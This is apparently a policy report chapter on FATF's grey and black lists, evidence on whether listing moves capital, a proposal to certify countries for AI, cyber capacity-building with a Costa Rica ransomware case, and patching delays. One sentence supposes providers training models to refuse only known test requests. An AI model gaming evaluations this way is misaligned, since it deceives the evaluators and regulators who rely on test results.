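FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries and territories in June. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, records four removals and no additions in October. That leaves 18 on the grey list: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. Vietnam is in the most trouble. FATF told it in October to make tangible improvements by the next meeting or face further steps.

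The black list, formally "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action", contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. For North Korea, these include closing its banks' foreign branches and ending correspondent relationships, through which banks move money for one another across borders. For Myanmar, FATF asks only that banks check customers and payments more carefully. It warned in October that it would go further if Myanmar did too little about the scams run from its territory, according to webindia123's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Cte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* (2026).

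The grey list carries no formal penalty. FATF does not ask banks for extra checks on grey-listed countries, and it opposes cutting off whole classes of customers. American banks should consider FATF's position when they assess risk, according to a government notice reprinted in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Since June 30, 2026, British firms have had to apply automatic enhanced checks only to black-listed countries (HM Treasury, *Money Laundering Advisory Notice*, 2026).

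FATF's black and grey lists don't show which countries are safe havens for cybercriminals. FATF judges how well a country controls money, and a country can have well-supervised banks while its police ignore hackers. Of the eight countries that scored highest in the World Cybercrime Index, only North Korea is on either list. Russia is on neither. Myanmar is on the black list and Laos is on the grey list, but Cambodia, which has the same kind of scam compounds, is on neither.

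### Why a list without penalties might work

The political scientist Julia Morse gave the best-known explanation in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), and developed it in her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022). When a country is listed, foreign banks start to treat business there as risky. They ask for more documents, delay payments, charge more or close accounts. The country's own banks need foreign banks to move money abroad, so they lose business and press their government to pass the laws FATF wants. A finance minister may find the country's biggest banks much harder to ignore than foreign officials.

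A foreign bank can have good reason to leave a grey-listed country even if nearly all the payments it handles there are honest. Bankers call this kind of withdrawal de-risking. Suppose a bank earns $200,000 a year from a small country's banks and spends $100,000 on checks. If the listing raises the cost of checks to $250,000, the bank loses $50,000 a year by staying. In a bigger country where it earns $20 million, it would pay for the extra checks and stay, so de-risking is likely to hit small, poor countries hardest.

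This kind of pressure could harm B less than the sanction in the example of countries A and B, which raised B's protection from 50% to 75% but left B 0.7 worse off. Suppose foreign banks instead punish B only when its effort falls below the level that gives 75% protection, and A matches whatever B does. Meeting that standard leaves B only about 0.2 worse off, so the threat of any larger punishment is enough to make B comply, and B never suffers the punishment.

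However, the banks can only punish failures that somebody has measured. If B can satisfy the evaluators by spending 0.1 on a law that nobody enforces, it will do that, and protection will stay at 50%. Morse's chain could therefore work exactly as she describes without improving protection.

### Whether money really leaves

FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, and weak controls may put off investors whether or not a country is listed. Banks can also read a country's evaluation more than a year before the listing, so they may have already reacted by then. A simple comparison of listed and unlisted countries can't separate the effect of listing from the effects of weak controls and earlier reactions.

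Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that grey-listing cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. This is the largest of the well-known estimates, so governments that want to alarm their parliaments into acting have a strong incentive to quote it.

Lagarda and Verastegui Lira, whose estimate of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP is much lower, tried to separate the effect of the listing from everything that came before it. In one approach, they used machine learning to choose which of many economic conditions to control for, then measured how far flows in the quarters around a listing departed from what those conditions predicted. In the other, they compared flows just before and after the publication date, reasoning that little else about a country changes that suddenly. Inflows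 dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at that date. Outflows changed less, and less consistently.

The two studies use different units. For a country with a GDP of $100 billion a year, a loss of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP is $325 million to $650 million a quarter. If the loss lasts all year, it totals $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion, compared with $7.6 billion on the IMF estimate.

Lagarda and Verastegui Lira found that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list, probably because banks that have closed a relationship have to pay to set it up again. The country in the example would still be missing between $0.4 billion and $1.6 billion a year. This gives listed countries less reason to reform, though it gives countries near the threshold more reason to avoid being listed.

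Other evidence is mixed. A 2016 study by Collin and colleagues, reviewed by Lagarda and Verastegui Lira, used monthly records from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send one another payment messages. It found that the number of payments listed countries received fell by 7% to 10%, while the number they sent did not change consistently. But Kudrle (2009) found little effect on 38 tax havens, Balakina and colleagues (2017) found no consistent effect on foreign banking claims in 126 countries, and Farias and de Almeida (2014) found almost no effect on stock markets and exchange rates.

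Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) doubt that listing drives money out of a country at all. The strongest earlier evidence was a statistical link between listing and a fall in what a country's banks owe to foreigners. They reran that analysis with a more complete record of the lists and corrected for countries being listed at different times, because the usual method can treat countries listed years earlier as an unaffected comparison group for newly listed ones. They then found no statistically significant link between listing and bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

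Case-Ruchala and Nance then looked at how banks decide, and found two reasons why a listing might not matter much. Banks have to consult dozens or even hundreds of lists, many of which conflict. They also buy up-to-date risk profiles of individual customers from specialist companies, and a FATF listing is vague by comparison. Case-Ruchala and Nance conclude that governments reform because of a "rational myth", the belief that the list hurts, although it mostly doesn't.

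I think grey-listing probably causes a modest loss, concentrated in certain countries. A result that isn't statistically significant can't rule out a loss of 1% or 2% of GDP, because capital flows vary by much more than that from year to year. Lagarda and Verastegui Lira also found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital, so an average over all listed countries may hide them. But they measured flows in a short window around the listing, so their result is weaker evidence about the years that follow. The IMF's 7.6% looks too high compared with either study.

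If Case-Ruchala and Nance are right, the list's power is fragile. A finance minister who reads their study has less reason to hurry, and so does one who hears that British firms no longer have to automatically apply enhanced checks to grey-listed countries.

### Laws, enforcement and crime

The best evidence is on whether listing leads countries to pass laws. Morse (2019) found that listed countries criminalized the financing of terrorism sooner than others did. That fits her account of pressure from banks, but listed countries have also promised FATF to carry out a plan, which may include passing such a law. Her result is therefore stronger evidence that listing works than of any one reason why it works.

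It is much less clear whether countries enforce these laws. FATF does check for enforcement before it removes a country from the grey list. Côte d'Ivoire had to show a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions, and Monaco had to seize more property that its police suspected came from crime. These are real changes in what officials do, but FATF itself set the tasks and judged the results, and for some of Bulgaria's tasks it asked only for "initial implementation". A country can also increase prosecutions by picking small, easy cases. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), in a study that Lagarda and Verastegui Lira cite, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

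Ratings from the previous round of evaluations suggest that enforcement is still poor almost everywhere. Only 43% of FATF's members and 14% of the countries in its regional bodies reached a high or substantial level of effectiveness, according to the trade publication AML Intelligence. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had low ratings. That is an average of about nine low ratings out of 11 per country, and six are enough to trigger a review. Because these ratings came after decades of pressure, we can't tell from them how much worse enforcement would have been without it.

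None of these studies measures the third outcome, less crime. Lagarda and Verastegui Lira say that their results concern financial pressure, not whether money laundering falls. Nobody has a good count of laundered money to compare before and after a listing. A fall in payments is not a substitute, because some of the lost payments may have been honest and others may have moved to channels that aren't recorded. In its plans for Iraq and Nepal, FATF asks both governments to deal with informal or illegal money-transfer networks, which customers might use when banks turn them away.

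A country can pass the right laws and still be far from stopping fraud. Thomson said that in Thailand, stolen money can leave the financial system three to five minutes after it leaves the victim's account, while victims take an average of 20 hours to realize what has happened. About 70% of scam victims never report the crime, webindia123 reported from the same press conference. Better prosecutions would do little for most victims unless banks also stop suspicious payments before they go through.

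### Who pays for the pressure

The losses fall on people who had nothing to do with money laundering, such as an importer who can't get trade credit or a family that relies on money from relatives abroad. De Koker and colleagues (2023), in another study that Lagarda and Verastegui Lira review, link grey-listing to less development aid and lending from international institutions, so the public money that might have offset private losses may shrink as well. FATF repeatedly asks banks not to disrupt remittances and humanitarian aid, but a bank that loses money by continuing to serve a listed country has little reason to comply.

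Pressure also works only if a government is able to do better. Suppose a unit of effort costs country B 4 instead of 1, because it has few trained investigators and its courts barely function. B then does nothing, since even the first unit costs more than the 2 that protection is worth to it. With a sanction of 2 for each failure, B still does nothing and loses another 2. If the sanction stayed and someone halved B's costs, B would choose the effort that gives 50% protection, which is the case for combining pressure with aid.

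Haiti and South Sudan look more like this second B than the first. FATF praises Haiti's efforts during a security crisis, but Haiti has been on the list for more than five years and has missed every deadline. AML Intelligence reports that the same officials often have to carry out the reforms and write the progress reports. The October 2024 rules should spare some of these countries. In October 2026, FATF also agreed to give low-capacity countries more support without changing its standards.

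A second complaint is that the list falls on poor countries while the rich financial centers that handle most of the world's dirty money escape it. Tom Keatinge of RUSI argues in its *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) that FATF should hold international financial centers to higher standards. The complaint is partly out of date. Monaco spent more than two years on the list, and Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands, where many foreigners register companies, are still on it. But none of the largest financial centers is listed. FATF's members, which include the United States, Britain and Switzerland, decide who goes on the list.

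FATF (2022) says it revised the process so that its lists would target the countries that pose the greatest risk to the financial system. The revised process has not yet had its first real test. Early evaluations in the new round covered Austria, Italy and Singapore (FATF, 2026), and then Canada and Türkiye. In October FATF adopted the evaluations of Mexico and the United States, which it will publish in December. If listing takes as long as it did for the countries listed in 2026, a bad result would put Singapore on a list around the middle of 2027 at the earliest, and the United States no earlier than the spring of 2028.

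### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) borrows from FATF in proposing an international AI organization that would certify countries. The organization would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country's regulators enforce them on the companies there, but it would not inspect the companies itself. This is one way to build an institution around the weakest-link view, because a country that let a lax provider operate would lose its certificate.

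Under the proposal, certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export important inputs, such as specialized chips, to those countries, and a country might have to adopt both rules to keep its own certificate. Unlike with the grey list, the pressure would come from governments that had agreed to apply it, so the plan doesn't depend on the step in Morse's argument that Case-Ruchala and Nance dispute. But each ban would cost the country imposing it, while FATF's members pay nothing when a foreign bank leaves Laos.

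Banks react to a list partly because they fear their own regulators. AI companies would need a similar reason to act on one, such as liability for what their customers in uncertified countries do. The services they could withhold differ a good deal in how quickly a country would feel the loss and how easily it could work around it.

| What an uncertified country would lose | How fast the loss would be felt | Easiest way around it |
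|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Slowly, because chips already delivered keep working | Smuggling, or chips from another uncertified country |
| Foreign cloud computing | Within days | Renting through a company in a certified country |
| Leading AI models | At once | Illegal resellers, or an open-weight model |
| Export markets for goods made with AI | Over months or years | Hiding which model helped to make the product |

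Cloud computing is the most similar to banking. It is a continuing service, many local businesses depend on it, and the provider can withdraw it quickly. Local software companies would have the same reason to complain to their government as local banks do. Access to models is similar, as the withdrawal of Mythos 5 showed, but a country that fears being cut off may prefer building its own supply to earning a certificate. The import ban looks weakest, because customs officers can't tell which model wrote the software in a product such as a washing machine.

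An AI organization would have a big advantage over FATF. Nobody can count laundered money, but testers can send the same harmful requests to every provider and count the refusals, as AISI did on a small scale with DeepSeek. A certificate could depend on these results, so a government could not earn it with an unenforced law. Providers might train their models to refuse only the test requests, so the organization would have to keep the requests secret and change them often.

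The greater difficulty is that the pressure would have to work on countries such as China. FATF's lists have weighed mostly on countries that need foreign finance far more than foreign banks need them. The most capable open-weight models come from China, which has its own chip industry, cloud companies and a large home market. American companies already use Chinese models, so an import ban would hurt them too. Refusing China a certificate would be more like grey-listing the United States, which FATF has never done, than like grey-listing Bolivia.

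Certification could do more in smaller countries where companies host open-weight models or illegally resell access to closed ones. Those companies mostly depend on imported chips, and their governments have less to lose by regulating them than China would by restricting DeepSeek. A certificate could require every host to screen requests, which would make it harder for misusers to switch to one that doesn't. The existing grey list may be a better tool against gangs that use AI for fraud, since they need to launder money whichever model they use.

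### When a model can be downloaded

A gang has to launder the money from each new crime, so if a country improves its controls, later money becomes harder to launder there even if earlier money got through. It therefore makes sense for FATF to give a country years to improve and then take it off the grey list.

Once a model's files have left the country, people everywhere have copies, and withdrawing the country's certificate punishes it without protecting anyone. Pressure would have to work before publication, so the government must expect to lose its certificate quickly and care enough about that to stop the company. FATF took at least 17 months to go from adopting an evaluation to listing a country, while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months in hacking ability. An AI organization that worked at FATF's speed would still be discussing one model after the next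 few had been released.

The process for leaving the list would also need rethinking. Bulgaria could fix its supervision of currency exchanges and show inspectors the result. But a country can't recall a dangerous model that one of its companies has published, so the organization could only ask the country to prevent the next release. If the country could never be certified again, it would have no reason to comply.

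Certification would still give some leverage over downloaded copies as long as most misusers have to rent hardware, because a country could lose its certificate for letting companies rent it out without checks.

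## Cyber capacity-building and whether help lifts the weakest countries

Listing a country can push its government to pass laws, but it doesn't produce the investigators, judges and engineers who make the laws work. Capacity-building is aid meant to fill that gap. Donors help a country write cybercrime laws, train its police and judges, and adopt security standards for ministries and utilities. They also help it set up an incident-response team, a group of specialists whom organizations can call when attackers get in. In the earlier example, country A gained by paying for country B's defenses, so rich countries may offer this aid out of self-interest as well as generosity.

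### Who runs the programs and who pays

The Council of Europe trains officials to use its Budapest Convention. Its project Global Action on Cybercrime Enhanced started in December 2023, mostly with European Union money. According to the EU Global Threats programme's *GLACY-e*, the project supports 26 countries, and eight countries in Africa, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region act as hubs that pass on what they have learned to their neighbors. *Global Action on Cybercrime Enhanced (GLACY-e)*, an entry in the Cybil Portal's public database of such projects, lists the project's aims as consistent laws, police who can work with foreign police, courts that can handle electronic evidence, and hubs that can train others.

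Since 2021, the World Bank has had a cybersecurity trust fund paid for by several rich countries. Development banks also lend much larger sums for digital projects in which security is one item among many. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) approved three such projects in the Dominican Republic, worth more than $200 million together, according to its *2025 Cybersecurity Report* (2025). The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), a network of governments, companies and researchers, mainly coordinates donors and matches them with countries that want help.

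Aid from one government to another can be large for the country that gets it. In early 2023, the United States pledged $25 million to Albania after Iranian cyberattacks, and $25 million to Costa Rica a month later. World totals are hard to work out because a donor government's money rarely comes from a single institution, according to EUISS's *The future of cyber capacity building*.

American funding became much less certain in 2025. President Trump froze most foreign aid in January, and the government closed USAID, its development agency, in July. In January 2026, the United States announced it was also leaving the GFCE. The 2023 pledges are therefore a poor guide to the help a country attacked today could expect.

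### How Oxford scores a country

Donors need a way to tell which countries are weak. The best-known method is the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model (CMM), which Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre developed. By June 2025, the center and its partners had carried out more than 140 reviews in over 96 countries, according to its *CMM Reviews Around the World*. The World Bank took part in reviews of about 30 of these countries.

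The model divides a country's defenses into five dimensions: policy, culture, knowledge, law and technology. Each dimension contains several factors, such as incident response, and each factor contains several aspects. Reviewers place each of the more than fifty aspects at one of five stages.

| Stage | Score | What reviewers find |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 1 | Nothing, or only early discussions |
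| Formative | 2 | Some activity, but new, disorganized or poorly defined |
| Established | 3 | Working arrangements, but little thought about where money does the most good |
| Strategic | 4 | Deliberate choices about what matters most for this country |
| Dynamic | 5 | The ability to change strategy quickly as threats change |

A team of two to four people usually visits for three or four days and holds about ten group discussions with officials, police, companies and civil society. In the first round, Latin American and Caribbean countries filled in questionnaires instead. The government then goes over the ratings with the reviewers until they agree, which can take up to another year. This catches mistakes, but it also gives a government a chance to argue for a better score.

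The official score of a factor is the lowest stage among its aspects, so the model uses a weakest-link rule. If a country scores 4, 3 and 3 on three aspects of incident response and 1 on the fourth, its official score is 1, although the average is 2.75. A donor could raise the official score only by working on the fourth aspect.

### What maturity goes with

In 2019, the Oxford researchers first studied whether maturity makes a difference. *Cyber Security Capacity*, by Dutton, Creese and colleagues, used data from about 120 countries and found that internet users had better experiences in countries with more capacity, even after allowing for wealth. The team had few maturity reviews at the time, so it estimated capacity from other published indicators.

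Creese, Dutton and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Cybersecurity Capacity Building* with actual reviews of 73 countries, but averaged the scores instead of taking the lowest. The average country scored 1.67, and 58 of the 73 scored below 2. They then compared countries with similar income per person, numbers of internet users and shares of people online.

| Outcome | Countries with data | Average | With one more stage of maturity |
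|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed share of software on personal computers | 40 | 69% | 18 points lower |
| Share of computers that reported malware to Microsoft | 41 | 23% | 5 points lower, not statistically significant |
| Use of digital technology, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 58 | about 3.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 higher |
| Citizens' freedom and political voice, on a scale of about −2.5 to 2.5 | 73 | 0.2 | 0.6 higher |

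Malware, the outcome closest to security, gave the weakest result. Judging by the margin of error, one more stage could be associated with anything from 15 points less malware to 4 points more. Creese and colleagues use piracy as an indirect measure because unlicensed software often misses security updates. The current version of the model also scores intellectual-property laws, so if the earlier reviews did too, part of the link with piracy comes from the scoring itself.

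These findings come from a single snapshot of each country, so a well-run government could explain both the high maturity and the good outcomes. The link between maturity and political freedom makes this more likely, since a better incident-response team is unlikely to give people more say in elections. Maturity also depends a good deal on money. Creese and colleagues estimate that doubling a country's income per person is associated with a rise of only about 0.15 of a maturity stage, but incomes in the sample differ by a factor of nearly 200. Creese, Dutton and Esteve-González (2021), in *The social and cultural shaping of cybersecurity capacity building*, similarly found that development and the scale of internet use explained most regional differences among 78 countries.

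The bigger gap is that these studies measure capacity, not aid. Even if mature countries are safer, a donor can't learn from them how much maturity a million dollars buys. The outcomes also leave out attacks that people in the country launch against foreigners.

Repeated reviews give slightly better evidence of whether aid helps. Latin America and the Caribbean had three rounds, in 2016, 2020 and 2025, and IDB reports that 12 countries improved by at least half a stage in three or more dimensions. The gap between the region's strongest and weakest countries also narrowed after 2020, according to GCSCC's *Third OAS–IDB Cybersecurity Report 2025 based on CMM published*. Capacity-building is meant to produce these results, but the region also got richer and suffered several high-profile attacks over the same years, which could also explain them. The reviewers have no similar region without aid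 to compare it with.

### What program evaluations count

Most published evaluations of single programs don't fill this gap, because they count what the program delivered. According to the UK government's *CSSF Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (23/24)*, Britain's cyber program in Africa achieved "almost all of its outputs" in 2023–24 and only then brought in an outside evaluator. A UK government review with the same title gave the Indo-Pacific program marks of 3 or 4 for such things as access to training courses. Britain's global program wrote up 11 "change stories", according to the government's *CSSF Annual Review (23/24)*. Officials had already recommended fewer projects and a new approach to evaluation in the government's *Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (21/22)*.

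In one of the change stories, Britain paid for threat reports from Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines, and national response teams used them to shorten the time that one type of network equipment stayed open to attack. An outsider could check the effect of such a project by counting exposed machines before and after it, and comparing them with machines in countries that got no reports. Most training courses don't produce results that are as easy to count.

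The Oxford center (GCSCC) agrees that the evidence is thin. Its *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation* attributes this to underdeveloped methods and inconsistent use of them. *Driving impact*, also from GCSCC, reports that participants at a GCSCC workshop complained that evaluation is underfunded and that nobody has long-term data across projects. Donors could learn much more by staggering their help. If twenty countries qualify and there is money for ten, the other ten can start two years later and serve as a comparison in the meantime.

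### Costa Rica before and after 2022

When attackers struck, Costa Rica had a national cybersecurity strategy for 2017–2021 and a national response team, and it had gone through two maturity reviews, but it had few specialists. The science and technology ministry found that 188 of 226 public institutions (83%) had no specialized security staff, according to QCostaRica's *Most institutions in Costa Rica do not have cybersecurity personnel*.

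On April 17, 2022, the Russian-linked ransomware gang Conti began an attack on Costa Rica that targeted more than 30 ministries. Thousands of people lost medical appointments, trade stopped and government workers went unpaid, according to AS/COA's *LatAm in Focus*. Conti demanded $10 million, but the government refused to pay. A second gang, Hive, attacked in late May. AS/COA puts the cost at about $30 million a day. At that rate, two months would have cost $1.8 billion, well over 2% of the country's yearly output, so the figure probably applies to the worst days.

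Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Israel and Spain were the first to help, according to Cyber Law Toolkit's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*. The United States also offered up to $10 million for information on Conti's leaders. Nearly a year later, the White House promised $25 million in aid at the request of Costa Rica's president, CyberScoop's *White House announces $25 million in cybersecurity aid to Costa Rica* reported. By AS/COA's figure, that was less than the attack cost in one day. The money would fund a central operations center to monitor government networks, along with training, hardware and software, but it needed approval from Congress, according to Security Magazine's *US announces $25M to bolster Costa Rica's cybersecurity*.

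Costa Rica also made its own changes, opening the operations center and issuing a 2024 decree that requires public institutions to report incidents within 24 hours and undergo regular audits. Spain is helping it build a digital forensics laboratory. But Radu (2025) found in *Countering Ransomware* that the country still lacks a complete institutional framework for cybersecurity.

The first serious test came in November 2024. Attackers disabled online services at Costa Rica's migration agency and then hit RECOPE, the state oil refinery, with ransomware. RECOPE switched to manual operations and kept selling fuel, according to The Tico Times' *Major Cyberattack Disrupts Costa Rica RECOPE Digital Systems* (2024). The newspaper's *Cyberattacks on Costa Rican Institutions Raise Concerns* (2024), which also covers the RECOPE attack, describes how the broadcaster Repretel limited the damage from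 an attack by quickly disconnecting its systems. The attackers demanded $5 million from RECOPE, and the minister said the country would not pay "a single colón", The Tico Times reported. The US sent support through FALCON, a program that gives allies rapid help during an attack. *Ransomware Attack on Costa Rica Refinery Tests New US Response Program*, by Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, quotes the American cyber ambassador calling this "digital solidarity in action".

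A refinery that keeps selling fuel is a much better outcome than a government that can't pay its staff. But the 2024 attackers hit a few organizations rather than thirty ministries, so the milder outcome could be due as much to a smaller attack as to a stronger defense.

A less encouraging case came in February 2026, when Costa Rica learned that intruders with possible ties to China had taken data from ICE, the state electricity and telephone company. Mandiant, Google's security company, gave the warning, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Accuses China-Linked Group of Cyber Espionage Attack on ICE* (2026). In this case, a foreign company with very broad visibility into attacks noticed the intrusion before the country's own defenders raised the alarm, much as the best-shot view would predict.

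Recorded attacks on Costa Rica have kept rising. The ministry said in November 2026 that incidents in public institutions had gone from 15 to 35 in a year, and that it had counted more than 75,000 attempts this year against the bodies it monitors (Pacheco (2026), in *Micitt*). Ransomware attacks on the country rose by 39% over a year and put it ninth in the world, behind Switzerland, where they rose by 103%, according to Microsoft figures reported by Murillo (2026), in *Costa Rica entre los 10 primeros en el mundo en recibir ataques*. More monitoring and compulsory reporting would raise the ministry's count of incidents even if nothing else changed, and the Swiss increase shows that attacks can rise quickly in a rich and well-prepared country too. Neither set of figures shows how bad things would have been without the aid. Radu also found no usable data on whether successful attacks had fallen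 in Costa Rica, though such data existed for Australia, France and Singapore.

### Stronger targets and stronger hosts

Nearly all the aid to Costa Rica made the country harder to attack. This helps Costa Ricans, but people in other countries benefit directly only when a country gets better at stopping offenders who live there.

Suppose a country suffers 100 successful attacks a year, and its own residents carry out another 100, of which 90 hit foreigners. Aid that halves the attacks on the country prevents 50. If the attackers redirect 30 of those to its neighbors, the world suffers 20 fewer attacks, but the neighbors suffer 30 more. Aid that halves the attacks its residents carry out also prevents 50, of which 45 would have hit foreigners.

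Supporters of capacity-building usually don't separate the two. *Advancing Cybersecurity Capacity Building* (Hohmann, Pirang and Benner, 2017) argues that one country's vulnerabilities create risks for others. BAE Systems, a defense contractor that does capacity-building work, calls cyberspace "only as resilient and prosperous as its weakest link" in *Understanding the Value of International Cyber Capacity Building* (2022). This is true of some targets, such as software suppliers with customers worldwide, but those suppliers are mostly in rich countries. Radu describes one such case, the REvil gang's 2021 attack on the American software company Kaseya, which reached more than 1,500 businesses in 17 countries.

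A better argument for strengthening targets starts from Radu's observation that most ransomware attacks are automated and opportunistic, and hit whichever systems turn out to be unprotected. Like the hacker in the earlier example who couldn't tell which shops were secure, these attackers waste attempts on well-defended systems. While that remains true, protecting Costa Rica reduces the gangs' total income a little and pushes few attacks elsewhere.

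Countries that host cybercriminals get help mostly from projects like GLACY-e, which trains police to find suspects and preserve data for foreign colleagues. Nigeria seems a good place for such projects. It ranks first for scams in the World Cybercrime Index, has joined the Budapest Convention and, with Germany, leads the diplomatic work of the Counter Ransomware Initiative. Yet the British program's projects in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa included security awareness for small companies and courses for poor students, which may be worthwhile but do little to catch scammers.

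The maturity reviews, the main measure of weak defenses, also cover few of the countries where the most harmful offenders live. Of the eight countries that scored highest in the World Cybercrime Index, only Nigeria and Britain have had a review. The reviewers are not at fault, since a review needs the government's cooperation.

Outsiders can sometimes shut down a gang without help from the victim or the host country, as American, German and Dutch authorities, working with Europol, did with Hive in January 2023. The shutdown protected Costa Rica and everyone else, and it depended on a few highly skilled police forces.

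### Whether help replaces a country's own spending

Another weakness of aid for targets is that the government may have been willing to pay for part of the protection itself. Country B from the earlier example values protection at 2 and would put in 0.69 units of effort for 50% protection. A donor could give B security equipment or pay half the cost of whatever B decides to do.

| Help | B's own spending | Donor's spending | B's protection |
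|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0 | 50% |
| Equipment worth 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Equipment worth 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Equipment worth 1 | 0 | 1 | 63% |
| Half of B's costs | 0.69 | 0.69 | 75% |

A gift of 0.69 adds no protection, because B cuts its own spending by the same amount. The same money given as a matching payment raises B's protection to 75%, because B gets the subsidy only for its own spending on protection.

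Real gifts probably don't replace local spending this neatly, because the example assumes that B could have bought the same thing, and a government with no specialists can't easily hire them at any price. Advice and training work more like the matching payment if they lower the cost of everything else B does, while equipment that B would have bought next year works more like the gift. The British reviews can't show which happened, because they score what the program delivered, not what the local government stopped paying for. A donor could find out by asking for the recipient's security budget before and after, or by making its money conditional on a local contribution.

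### Staff who leave, chosen friends and unwilling havens

One objection to training is that people leave. The Council of Europe's earlier project trained almost 3,000 police, prosecutors and judges over four years, according to Cybil Portal. If a fifth of those remaining left their jobs each year, fewer than 1,000 would still be there after five years. An engineer who leaves a ministry for a local bank still protects somebody in the country, but when a cybercrime detective leaves the police, foreigners lose the protection that the detective's training gave them.

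The best response to turnover is to train teachers. In Sri Lanka, local professionals taught 325 judges. If about a fifth of trained people leave each year, a country that wanted to keep 3,000 people trained would need to teach about 600 new ones a year, which is manageable if the courses no longer depend on visiting experts. The number trained is less useful to know than whether Sri Lanka still runs the courses and whether its judges now decide cases better.

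A second complaint is that donors favor friendly countries. The American official who announced the aid to Costa Rica openly linked it to competition with Russia and China, and said the country's president thought its support for Ukraine might have made the attack worse. Albania is a NATO member that had just broken off relations with Iran. Donors have agreed in principle to follow the recipient's priorities, and Costa Rica did ask for the money. A political motive doesn't make an operations center less effective. But if aid goes to friendly countries that have just suffered a famous attack, a poor country with many offenders and few allies will wait longest, although it should come first on the weakest-link view.

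Training also can't make an unwilling haven such as Russia cooperate, though defenders of capacity-building can fairly reply that it is meant for governments that would act if they could.

An unwilling government can replace a willing one. Oxford researchers and the World Bank reviewed Myanmar in 2018, and the army seized power there in 2021. Whatever skills its officials had gained then served a government that jails its critics. GLACY-e ties its training for courts to human rights standards, which helps as long as a government respects them. The risk of such a change is also a reason to fund skills that are hard to misuse, such as restoring a hospital's files, in countries whose politics look unstable.

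### Capacity for AI at the United Nations

The UN now does its own work on AI capacity. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for May 2027. Governments, companies and researchers exchange views at the dialogues but don't negotiate treaties, and the process relies on voluntary contributions because it got no new money from the UN's regular budget, according to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026).

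In this setting, "capacity" mostly means access. More than 150 countries have no large AI data center, and 118 take no part in existing international AI governance initiatives. Camelli and de Mooij therefore propose regional hubs, shared computing power, data in more languages and a voluntary fund. These measures are meant to let more countries benefit from AI, but few of them would help police deal with its misuse.

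Two other parts of their plan come closer. One is a common framework for testing the most capable models, which many countries can't test themselves. The other is a declaration on protecting elections and showing where online content comes from, which concerns propaganda. Neither would train investigators to request records from a hosting company or response teams to recognize an attack by AI agents. Countries would probably need these skills most, and the existing cybercrime projects seem better suited to teaching them than the UN dialogue.

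A regional computing hub that runs open-weight models for the public would also give misusers turned away elsewhere another host to try. The hub could be stricter than many commercial hosts if its founders include identity checks and a misuse classifier from the start. If they leave safeguards for later, the aid could create the sort of lax provider that other countries worry about.

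## Whether fixes found by the strongest defenders reach everyone in time

A country that gets no aid can still benefit when someone elsewhere finds and fixes a flaw in software it uses. The best-shot view relies on this, but the fix protects a computer only if whoever runs it installs the fix before attackers use the new code to work out what the flaw was.

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Hospitals and water plants were among the likely targets.

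### How quickly attackers and owners move

Web-hosting companies use a program called cPanel to manage their customers' sites. In April 2026, its maker disclosed a flaw that let strangers control a server without logging in. According to MacDonald (2026), in *Field Notes*, the fix came about four hours after the first notice, and somebody published working attack code 27 hours after that notice. Owners therefore had about 23 hours to install the fix before the code was public. Censys' *The cPanel Situation Is…* reports that several parties seem to have used the flaw even earlier, within 24 hours of its disclosure. An owner who installs the fix after a break-in still has to find and remove the intruder.

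Censys, a company that scans the internet, found about 1.1 million cPanel servers that anyone could reach. Most hid their version number, and most of the rest ran old versions for which cPanel had published no fix, according to Censys' *April 30 Advisory*.

Owners usually move much more slowly than the cPanel attackers did. The 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, from the American telephone company Verizon, looked at flaws in firewalls and similar devices that attackers were already exploiting. Over a year, organizations completely fixed only about 54% of them, and took a median of 32 days to do so. If that median covers only the flaws they fixed, about 27% of all the flaws were fixed within 32 days.

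Small organizations probably do worse. Many small businesses run their websites on WordPress, which is free and needs no developer. In 2026, over 70% of the WordPress sites that Censys could reach ran outdated versions of PHP, the programming language behind WordPress, and only 14% had the latest WordPress update (Censys, *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?*, 2026). Version numbers can exaggerate the danger, though, because a fully patched Ubuntu server still reports an old PHP version (sonic0002, *PHP2Shell*, 2026).

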